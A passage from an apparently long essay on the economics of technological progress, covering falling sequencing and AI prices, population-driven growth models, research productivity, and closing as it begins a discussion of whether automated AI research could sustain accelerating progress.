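The cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35 percent a year until late 2007, when sequencing centres began to replace the older method, which read relatively few DNA fragments at a time, with machines that read millions at once. Over the next four years the cost fell more than 900-fold, which would have taken 16 years at the old rate. This drop came from a series of quick improvements, each worth much less than ten years of earlier progress, so by AI Impacts' definition it was a change of slope and not a discontinuity. From 2011 the cost fell more slowly on average than it had before late 2007, and a genome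 still cost about $500 in 2022.

A learning curve can't plausibly explain the break. If cost fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative sequencing, a 900-fold fall would take more than 30 doublings, or over a billion times as much sequencing. Lafond and colleagues could find no production data for DNA sequencing and left it out of their tests, so their study has no fitted curve for it. But even a forecaster who knew every future production figure in 2007 would have missed the fall, because experience with the old method gave no information about the cost of the new one.

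### Falling AI prices

AI is now getting cheaper faster than DNA sequencing did on average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

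The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, dropping by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A learning curve would also produce this slowdown, because a new product's first few doublings of production come quickly, so the data fit both explanations.

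Production figures are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If AI output grew at that rate, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would mean a learning rate of 86 percent, which is about as implausible as the figure for milk. Output has surely grown faster than chip sales, since better software gets more answers out of each chip. But output would have to grow about 20-fold a year for the learning rate to be even as low as the transistor's, and about 2,900-fold a year for it to be as low as Wright's.

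Most of the fall in price also comes from replacing one model with another. Using 21,024 posted prices, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of the same model fell by about 10 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, while the price of the same quality, from whichever model supplied it, fell by about 52 percent a year. Only the first figure is comparable to Wright's aircraft case, where the design stayed fixed and the factory got better at making it.

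*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Hardware accounts for a fairly small part. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, a gain of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Chips have their own learning curve, so AI gets cheaper partly because chip factories gain experience, though chipmakers also needed ever more research to sustain that curve.

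All of these estimates are sensitive to how researchers measure quality and price. Leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's figure by almost as much as the difference between the 10 percent and 52 percent measures. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models produce much more text for each task. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be below cost. That could exaggerate the trend, but only if the subsidy kept growing as a share of cost, because a constant share would lower prices without making them fall faster.

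The fall in AI prices therefore looks like the fall in DNA sequencing prices, except that new methods arrive every few months instead of once. It is not a learning curve in Wright's sense, even if practice at running models contributes to it. Greater use of AI can still lower its price, but mainly by funding the research that produces the next model.

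## People and ideas: the feedback loop in long-run growth

Learning curves link technological progress to the number of units people have made, while an older theory links it to the number of people alive. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds a larger population, which then has still more ideas. If this loop is strong enough, growth accelerates. That could explain why growth was so slow for most of human history and so fast in the past two centuries.

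The loop depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is unusual among goods. Farmers can all use the same method of ploughing, for example, even though only one at a time can use a given plough. An invention takes the same work to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so technology can keep pace with a growing population even if each person is no more inventive than before.

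### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into equations. With a fixed amount of land, total output is

Y = A·P^α

A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to population, which Kremer puts at roughly two-thirds. Because α is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles output, so income per person falls as the land gets crowded.

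Kremer then adds two assumptions:

1. Population keeps up with technology. This idea comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Whenever income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income is back where it started. Income per person is A·P^(α−1), so it stays constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.
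2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore gP, where g is the research productivity of one person.

Together these make the growth rate of population equal to gP/(1 − α). Multiplying by P gives the number of people added each year:

dP/dt = cP², where c = g/(1 − α)

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so growth is hyperbolic. A population that starts out growing by 0.1 percent a year doubles after 500 years, again after another 250, and again after another 125, and it reaches infinity 1,000 years from the start.

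### A million years of population

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BC. Most of the figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. If the model is right, plotting the population's growth rate against its size should give a straight line through zero. Kremer found such a line, with growth rising by 0.524 percentage points for every billion people. The table compares the recorded growth after each date with the growth this slope implies.

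| Year | Population (millions) | Recorded growth per year | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line explains 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. But most of that variation comes from the past two centuries, and the line fits the ancient world badly. Population grew about 13 times as fast after 5000 BC as the slope implies. Kremer noticed some sign of a break around 200 BC and suggested that early populations grew partly by settling empty land. The slope is almost the same when fitted only to data after 200 BC, so the result doesn't depend on the ancient figures, though they don't add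 much support to it either.

A rising growth rate doesn't prove that population caused it, because each invention might make the next one easier however many people there are. Kremer calculates that for this explanation to match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold whenever the level of technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without anything close to an eightfold rise in its growth rate. This is a good argument against the simplest version of this explanation, though the feedback could have been strong in the past and weakened later.

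### Regions cut off from each other

Kremer's more original test uses the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If each region started with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people and should have progressed fastest.

Kremer chose the research productivity that gives the right population density for the Old World in 1500, then calculated what the model implies elsewhere.

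| Region | Land area (km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was ahead of the Aztecs and Maya, who had cities and farming. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, only about 680 square kilometres in area, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

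Five regions are a small sample, however, and the largest also had advantages unrelated to the number of inventors, including more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. Its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the recorded figure, and it requires research productivity about six times as high as the world population data imply. The comparison makes it more likely that population affects technology, but it can't show how much.

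### The 1960 doomsday equation

Three electrical engineers had found the same curve more than thirty years earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a formula to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In von Foerster and colleagues' formula for world population, the denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the predicted population becomes infinite. Kremer presumes that they were joking about infinity. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population figures of his time. Most animals compete for food, so their population growth slows as they get more crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic model of why humans would differ, but they suggested that people who can communicate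 form "coalitions" against nature, which get more effective as they grow.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula worked well for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still slightly above its prediction in 1994. But according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Someone who tracked only total population would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late. When the predicted doomsday arrived last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

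### The demographic transition

The loop broke at the link between better technology and more people. Kremer's simple model assumes that population responds instantly to any rise in income, but people can have only so many children. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises. This leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but at high incomes families choose to have fewer, partly because time away from work means giving up more pay and partly because parents spend more on educating each child. This change from large families to small ones is called the demographic transition.

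Kremer also built a fuller version of the model, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls. In this version, a long period of acceleration ends without famine or disaster. The world's population now grows by less than 1 percent a year. To stay on Kremer's line relating population growth to population size, it would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year, a rate very few countries have ever reached through births alone.

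More people may still produce more ideas, although new ideas may be getting harder to find. But technology no longer increases the number of people looking for them, so Kremer's loop gives no reason to expect further acceleration. Consistent with this, income per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

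### Hanson's growth eras

A few straight lines may describe long-run growth as well as one smooth curve does, as with the record of computing performance. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into eras of steady exponential growth. It uses world economic output instead of population, in a series by DeLong (1998), who took most of the underlying population figures from Kremer. Kremer and Hanson therefore interpret much the same data differently.

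Hanson fitted the series with two models. The first sums several exponentials, as if each were a separate economy. The second lets each new way of living replace the old one quickly or blend with it gradually.

| Era | Doubling time, added | Doubling time, blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | |
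| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In this account, a new era starts as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. A sector that makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every 15 years adds only about 0.05 percentage points to total growth, too little to notice. But if the rest of the economy barely grows, that sector will make up half of the total within a century. Hanson suggests science as a possible example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

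The blended version of Hanson's model has only one abrupt transition, from hunting to farming around 4900 BC, although people often cite him for abrupt transitions. Farmers needed the same land as hunters and so replaced them. Industry and farming helped each other, and Hanson found the transition from farming to industry so gradual that industry would not fully dominate until 2020.

The exponentials missed the data by less than 2 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. That comparison unfairly favours the exponentials, because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The blended version, which Hanson prefers, has also forecast poorly. Fitted to data up to 1900, it implied that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold. It also implied that the doubling time would keep falling from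 about 15 years towards 6.3, but by Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

In the blended version, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. If that happened again, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later restatement on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a shift to doubling every month or faster within about a century, with the change itself taking less than five years. The pattern is a reason to take another jump seriously, but it rests on only two past transitions in economic growth, so it is very weak evidence about the jump's date or speed.

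### Roodman's random histories

Plagues and lucky inventions would make world output stray from any smooth curve, even if the curve were right. Roodman built a hyperbolic model that includes such shocks and lets each one affect later growth. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model has an exponent of about 1.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. In one simulated history output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047.

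Because the model includes randomness, Roodman could measure how unusual real events were. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the model put actual world output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its simulations. The same test gave results above the 90th percentile for 1870 and 1913, and low ones for all four dates since 1990. Three high results in a row are hard to dismiss as luck. Even with random variation, the model doesn't easily produce the Industrial Revolution from earlier growth, and it predicts faster growth than the world has had in recent decades.

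Roodman also shows that the loop can run through investment instead of births. Suppose an economy invests part of its output in machines, skills, workers and research. If one generation doubles all of these and doubles technology too, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, which in this example triples every input, and output rises ninefold. Without better technology, doubling the other inputs would only double output.

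Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and when the model includes natural resources that run out, output collapses instead of exploding. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most likely cause of another acceleration because it could do the work of inventors without the population having to grow first.

### How good are the ancient data?

The numbers behind all these curves are very uncertain before about 1500. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an ancient trend.

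Whether population growth appears to have sped up after AD 1 depends on a guess about the population in that year. Kremer puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that it doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, which suggests acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, the doubling times are about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down. Other estimates in Kremer's appendix put the population around that time at 256 million and 300 million.

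McEvedy and Jones also said that their low figure for AD 1 was a better fit for the rising curve that everyone expected. A test of whether growth accelerated shouldn't rely on a number chosen partly because it fits that curve.

Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but argued that the question stays open without the data. Three separate exponentials need more parameters than one accelerating curve, and growth since 1500, where the data are better, doesn't look like a single exponential either. Roodman also replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises more slowly than that but still leads to a singularity. He granted, though, that growth may have sped up in episodes.

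Garfinkel is right that the ancient record can't confirm hyperbolic growth, but it can't confirm Hanson's eras of steady growth either. Garfinkel thinks growth before industry was probably too irregular to fit any simple curve. All sides accept that growth is far faster now than in ancient times, but they disagree about how it sped up, and only the last few centuries have good enough data to help settle the question.

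### The Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised first and kept unusually good records. In the older view, its economy stagnated until the late eighteenth century and then took off within a generation. The economist Walt Rostow dated the take-off to 1783–1802. Estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole in the 1960s supported this, showing output per person growing by about 1 percent a year at the end of the eighteenth century. A break that sharp would be evidence that growth came in separate eras with an abrupt transition between them.

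Later estimates made the change look much more gradual. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated. Nicholas Crafts's estimates, quoted in the British Academy lecture *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, put the growth of output per person at 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35 percent from 1780 to 1801. Because estimates of the economy's size around 1850 hardly changed, slower growth before then means that Britain was richer in the eighteenth century than historians had thought. Harley nearly doubled the estimate of mid-eighteenth-century industrial output.

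Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, restated this view against its critics, some of whom gave more weight to the fast-growing industries and found a break as early as the 1780s. Cotton and iron did grow very quickly, but they started as a small part of the economy, as Hanson's fast sector would. The gradual change is as consistent with Hanson's blended version as with a hyperbola, and is evidence mainly against a sudden take-off. Crafts's more recent *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* still finds that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate. It peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and again in the third quarter of the twentieth, with slower growth in between, which doesn't look much like a steadily rising curve.

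These revisions begin in 1700, too late to show whether growth had been building up for centuries. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity over that period, because when plague killed a large share of the population, the survivors had more land each and earned more, even if farming methods had not improved. The paper separates this effect from real improvements in productivity.

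They found no productivity growth before 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Kremer's loop would give a much gentler rise. The middle column below is Kremer's slope multiplied by the average world population of each period, then divided by three to convert population growth into technology growth.

| Period | Kremer's loop, per decade | English productivity, per decade |
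|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | about 0.7% | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | about 1.1% | 2% |
| 1810–1860 | about 1.9% | 5% |

England is one country, and it was ahead of most of the world by the nineteenth century, so its growth needn't match a model of the whole world. Still, three and a half centuries without growth are hard to reconcile with any theory in which technology gradually speeds up everywhere. The English record looks more like a new kind of growth that began around 1600 and later strengthened. That early start also doesn't fit a sudden take-off in the 1780s. But averages over long periods can make a gradual change look sudden, so the data don't show how abruptly growth began.

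The exact rates are less certain than the order. A 2021 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4 percent per decade between 1600 and 1810. Another draft of the study put it at 3 percent up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. In all versions, growth was zero before 1600 and sped up later, but the date of the speed-up varies by about forty years.

Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important to production. A factory needs far less land than a farm, so a growing workforce no longer ran into the same shortage of land. Kremer's model leaves out this change because it holds the importance of land fixed. Rapid population growth still held wages down in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which is the Malthusian part of the loop. But this effect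 was weak enough for wages to stay away from subsistence for long periods, even before industrialization.

The Industrial Revolution was a very large increase in the growth rate that took about two centuries, and England shows little sign of the long acceleration that Kremer's model implies. People at the time would have had trouble seeing the change in the national totals. By Crafts's figures, output per person in 1801 was growing only slightly faster than a century earlier, although the numbers of cotton mills and scientific journals were already growing at close to modern rates.

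## Returns to research: harder ideas and more combinations

In Kremer's model, technology improves twice as fast if twice as many people are alive. Research effort has grown much faster than the population since the 1930s, so on that assumption growth should have sped up enormously. Instead it stayed roughly steady. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that many other models of the time made the same wrong prediction, and proposed a version that avoids it. Its central equation is now the standard one:

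dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its progress per year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce falls by a factor of 2^β.
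- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent on A combines two opposing effects. Better technology gives researchers better tools, but they can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of such one-time discoveries from AI, where developers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. If the two effects leave percentage growth unchanged, β is 0. When β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation matches Kremer's assumption.

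With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation with exponent p = 1 − β. If β is positive, p is below 1, so percentage growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the evidence from traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, to mean that p is well below 1.

### Why steady progress takes more researchers

Suppose a technology improves by 2 percent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers stays at 100, and how many it would take to keep growth at 2 percent.

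| Year | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with 100 researchers | 2% | 1.25% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Researchers needed for 2% growth | 100 | 180 | 450 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

For growth to stay constant, the gain from extra effort has to cancel the rising difficulty exactly. That happens when

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times a technology's level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort grows at a steady rate. The relation has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production. In the example r is one-third, so cumulative effort must double three times for the technology to double once. Some estimates of r for AI software are above 1 and others are below.

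The number of researchers can outgrow the population only for a while, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. The world's population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so with r at one-third, technology would eventually improve by less than 0.33 percent a year. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) argues that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because people got more education and the world put a larger share of its effort into research. Growth could slow markedly when those increases end. The faster growth could also continue if talented people who were previously shut out become researchers, or if AI does the research.

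### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of college-educated men. Spending on equipment therefore counts as the researchers it could have paid for, and less talented researchers count for less if they earn less.

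"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by the end of that period. The steady doubling therefore depended on a very large and growing research workforce.

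Bloom and colleagues' 2017 draft has detailed results for other fields. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if λ is 1.

| What improved | Years | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy's productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
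| Corn yields, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton yields, with research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (it rose 1.7-fold) | −0.9 | |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | | |

Chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table, even though their research productivity fell 18-fold. That fall was spread over more than 21 doublings of transistor counts, so each doubling made further growth only about 15 percent harder. Chip research got harder quickly because companies did so much of it that the doublings came fast, whereas crop yields took 55 years to double roughly once.

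Returns were high, but growth in research effort still mattered a great deal. With these values, the equation gives a 1,000-fold rise in transistors per chip by 2014 if chip companies had kept research at its 1971 level. The actual rise was about 3 million-fold.

The values of r in different rows aren't directly comparable, because A has no natural unit. If a computer's usefulness grew with the square root of its transistor count, r would be 5 for transistors but 2.5 for usefulness. A high r for one metric therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress in what people want from the technology.

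For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years each decade. They measured research effort by the number of scientific publications. In 1985, cancer treatment saved more than eight additional years of life per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial, but by 2006 it saved just over one.

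The medical results are the least secure. Cancer research became 4.8 times less productive between 1975 and 2006 if effort is measured by clinical trials, but only 1.2 times less productive if it is measured by all publications. Its productivity also rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. A young field may get easier for a while as researchers develop methods and tools, so a constant β may not describe its whole history well.

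Ideas may get harder to find within each technology, and inventing new technologies to replace it, as electric power followed steam, was not enough to keep research productivity steady in the US economy as a whole. It halved about every 13 years. Most of the fall came from rising research effort, and less than a factor of two came from slower growth.

Other economists had suggested the reverse problem, that productivity within each product is constant but the national figures hide this because researchers are spread over more and more products. The results for chips, crops and individual companies count against this. Research productivity rose at only 12 percent of the 469 listed companies with usable data across three decades. An OECD essay on the slowdown also cites a review by Matt Clancy, which found that progress in American agriculture had slowed on broader measures than yields. Changes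 in climate and pests did not easily explain this slowdown.

### Is it ideas that are getting harder?

Some of the measured decline could come from counting the wrong research. Chip companies do more than work on fitting more transistors onto a chip. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's research by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the rise in effort shrank from 18-fold to 8-fold, which still implies a large decline in returns to research. The choice of which research to count matters more for crops, and for cotton it reverses the result.

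The equation also treats research effort as uniform. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Weighting people by their pay doesn't solve this, because it still lets many weak researchers replace one strong one.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues compare research spending directly with growth. Fort and colleagues split this into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and use patents to count the ideas. They match patents to Census Bureau records of American companies from 1977 onwards, including the many that were privately held.

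In their data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. The elasticity of a company's patents with respect to its research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the same percentage increase in spending came with a larger percentage increase in patents. Patents that later inventors cited often, or that broke with earlier work and attracted imitators, also became more common per dollar.

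Listed companies, by contrast, produced fewer patents per dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Their share of American patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. Bloom and colleagues drew their company-level evidence from listed companies, so part of the apparent decline in research productivity may reflect invention moving to companies outside the sample.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret and the patent office can change what it approves. But Fort and colleagues found that the link between patents and growth didn't weaken, which suggests that patents haven't simply become less valuable. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. The growth left over after accounting for patents did decline, especially after 2002. Regulation, market structure or a weaker flow of ideas between companies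 could be responsible, but the study doesn't establish which.

How far this contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends on what counts as one idea. They define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. In the Jones equation, if β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A each year in absolute terms but less in percentage terms. Chip researchers, for example, added far more transistors per person in 2014 than in 1971. If each patent adds a fixed amount to A, rising patents per dollar are hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4 but fit a β of 0.2 quite well.

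Both studies find that a large increase in research spending did not bring faster growth, but they differ on what would help. If ideas are harder to find, an economy needs ever more research to keep growing. If Fort and colleagues are right, research still produces inventions as well as it used to, and the obstacle is turning them into output. Adding researchers, human or automated, would not by itself remove that obstacle.

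Two other explanations concern the researchers and their employers. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that expanding research draws in people with less talent for it, and that the resulting fall in productivity is temporary. Bloom and colleagues' use of wages corrects for this difference in talent only if pay reflects research ability. They also suggest that established companies may now do more research to defend their market position, which would add to effort without adding much to growth. Each explanation could account for part of the 41-fold fall, but neither easily accounts for all of it.

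### Ideas as combinations

The Jones equation leaves out where ideas come from. Many ideas combine older ones, so each discovery makes more new ones possible. Fort and colleagues cite a 2025 study of drugs by Teng, which found that researchers have been discovering new functional groups (the parts of a molecule that determine how it reacts) more slowly, but that companies have made up for this with drugs that combine known groups.

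Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to produce better ones. With 100 varieties there are 4,950 possible pairs, with 1,000 about 500,000, and with 10,000 about 50 million. Each successful cross becomes a parent for later ones, so the number of possible pairs grows faster and faster.

A station that can test 5,000 crosses a year could try every pair of the first 100 varieties in about a year. With 1,000 varieties, it could test only 1 percent of the pairs each year, and with 10,000 varieties only 0.01 percent. From then on, having more possible crosses makes almost no difference to how many good varieties it finds. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. Jones (2021) notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that this leaves combinations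 with no formal role in the model's growth rate.

The final version of that paper, Jones (2023), gives combinations a larger role. Jones treats each new idea as a random draw, like a recipe whose quality is unknown until someone tries it. Only the best recipe found so far matters for productivity. With N ingredients that can each be included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes.

Suppose the chance that a recipe beats a given score halves with every extra point. The best of about 1,000 recipes will then score around 10, and doubling the number of recipes adds only about one point. Statisticians call such a distribution of scores thin-tailed, because very high scores are extremely rare.

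| Ingredients | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible recipes | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion trillion |
| Typical score of the best recipe | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The number of recipes grows much faster than the number of ingredients, but the best score only doubles each time the number of ingredients doubles. In this example, going from a score of 40 to 80 takes about a trillion times as many recipes as getting to 40 did. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the best score. Harder ideas and multiplying combinations can therefore together produce steady growth.

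The result depends on how rare the best recipes are. Earlier work by the economist Samuel Kortum used a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail. The odds that a recipe reaches a given score fall by the same factor each time that score doubles, rather than with each extra point.

| | Number of recipes doubles each generation | Number of ingredients doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
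| Fat tail | Exponential growth | Super-exponential growth |

Steady growth fits two of the four cases, so the historical record alone can't show whether combinations matter. It does count against the bottom-right case, at least for chips and for the US economy since the 1930s. If combinations had grown faster than the difficulty of finding good ones, growth should have sped up as research effort increased sharply.

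The thin-tailed case also assumes that people can evaluate all the recipes. At a billion tests a second, trying every combination of 80 ingredients would take about 38 million years. Jones therefore treats the processing of recipes as the constraint, rather than their supply, much as Weitzman did. Researchers partly overcome this constraint by using theory to rule out most combinations without testing them. Faster testing or better theory could speed up growth for a time, even in a field that already has far more possible ideas than anyone can try.

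## When automated research can sustain its own acceleration

Kremer's loop broke when better technology stopped leading to more people who could look for ideas. AI could restore the loop, because a company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, and a better model does better research. But the next ideas may be harder to find, so automating research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up.

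### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, described such a loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and thought that it would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Ord points out that this assumes each machine can go on to design the next. Written out in full, the argument runs:

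1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still.
4. Each improvement speeds up design work by more than it slows down the search for the next improvement.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore grow faster and faster.

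Good's conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth step, which he skipped. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

The gap still matters because some writers treat full automation of AI research as enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note this and quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would come close to the third step, but the fourth might still not follow.

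Good's first step, on the other hand, is more than the loop needs, because a machine that is worse than people at most things can still speed up research. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback changes from fading to growing when the ratio of its strength to the rate at which research gets harder passes 1. This ratio works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, and it doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of ability. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the ratio can pass 1 for the industry as a whole while it is still below 1 for each company.

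### The condition for acceleration

The Jones equation turns Good's missing step into a number:

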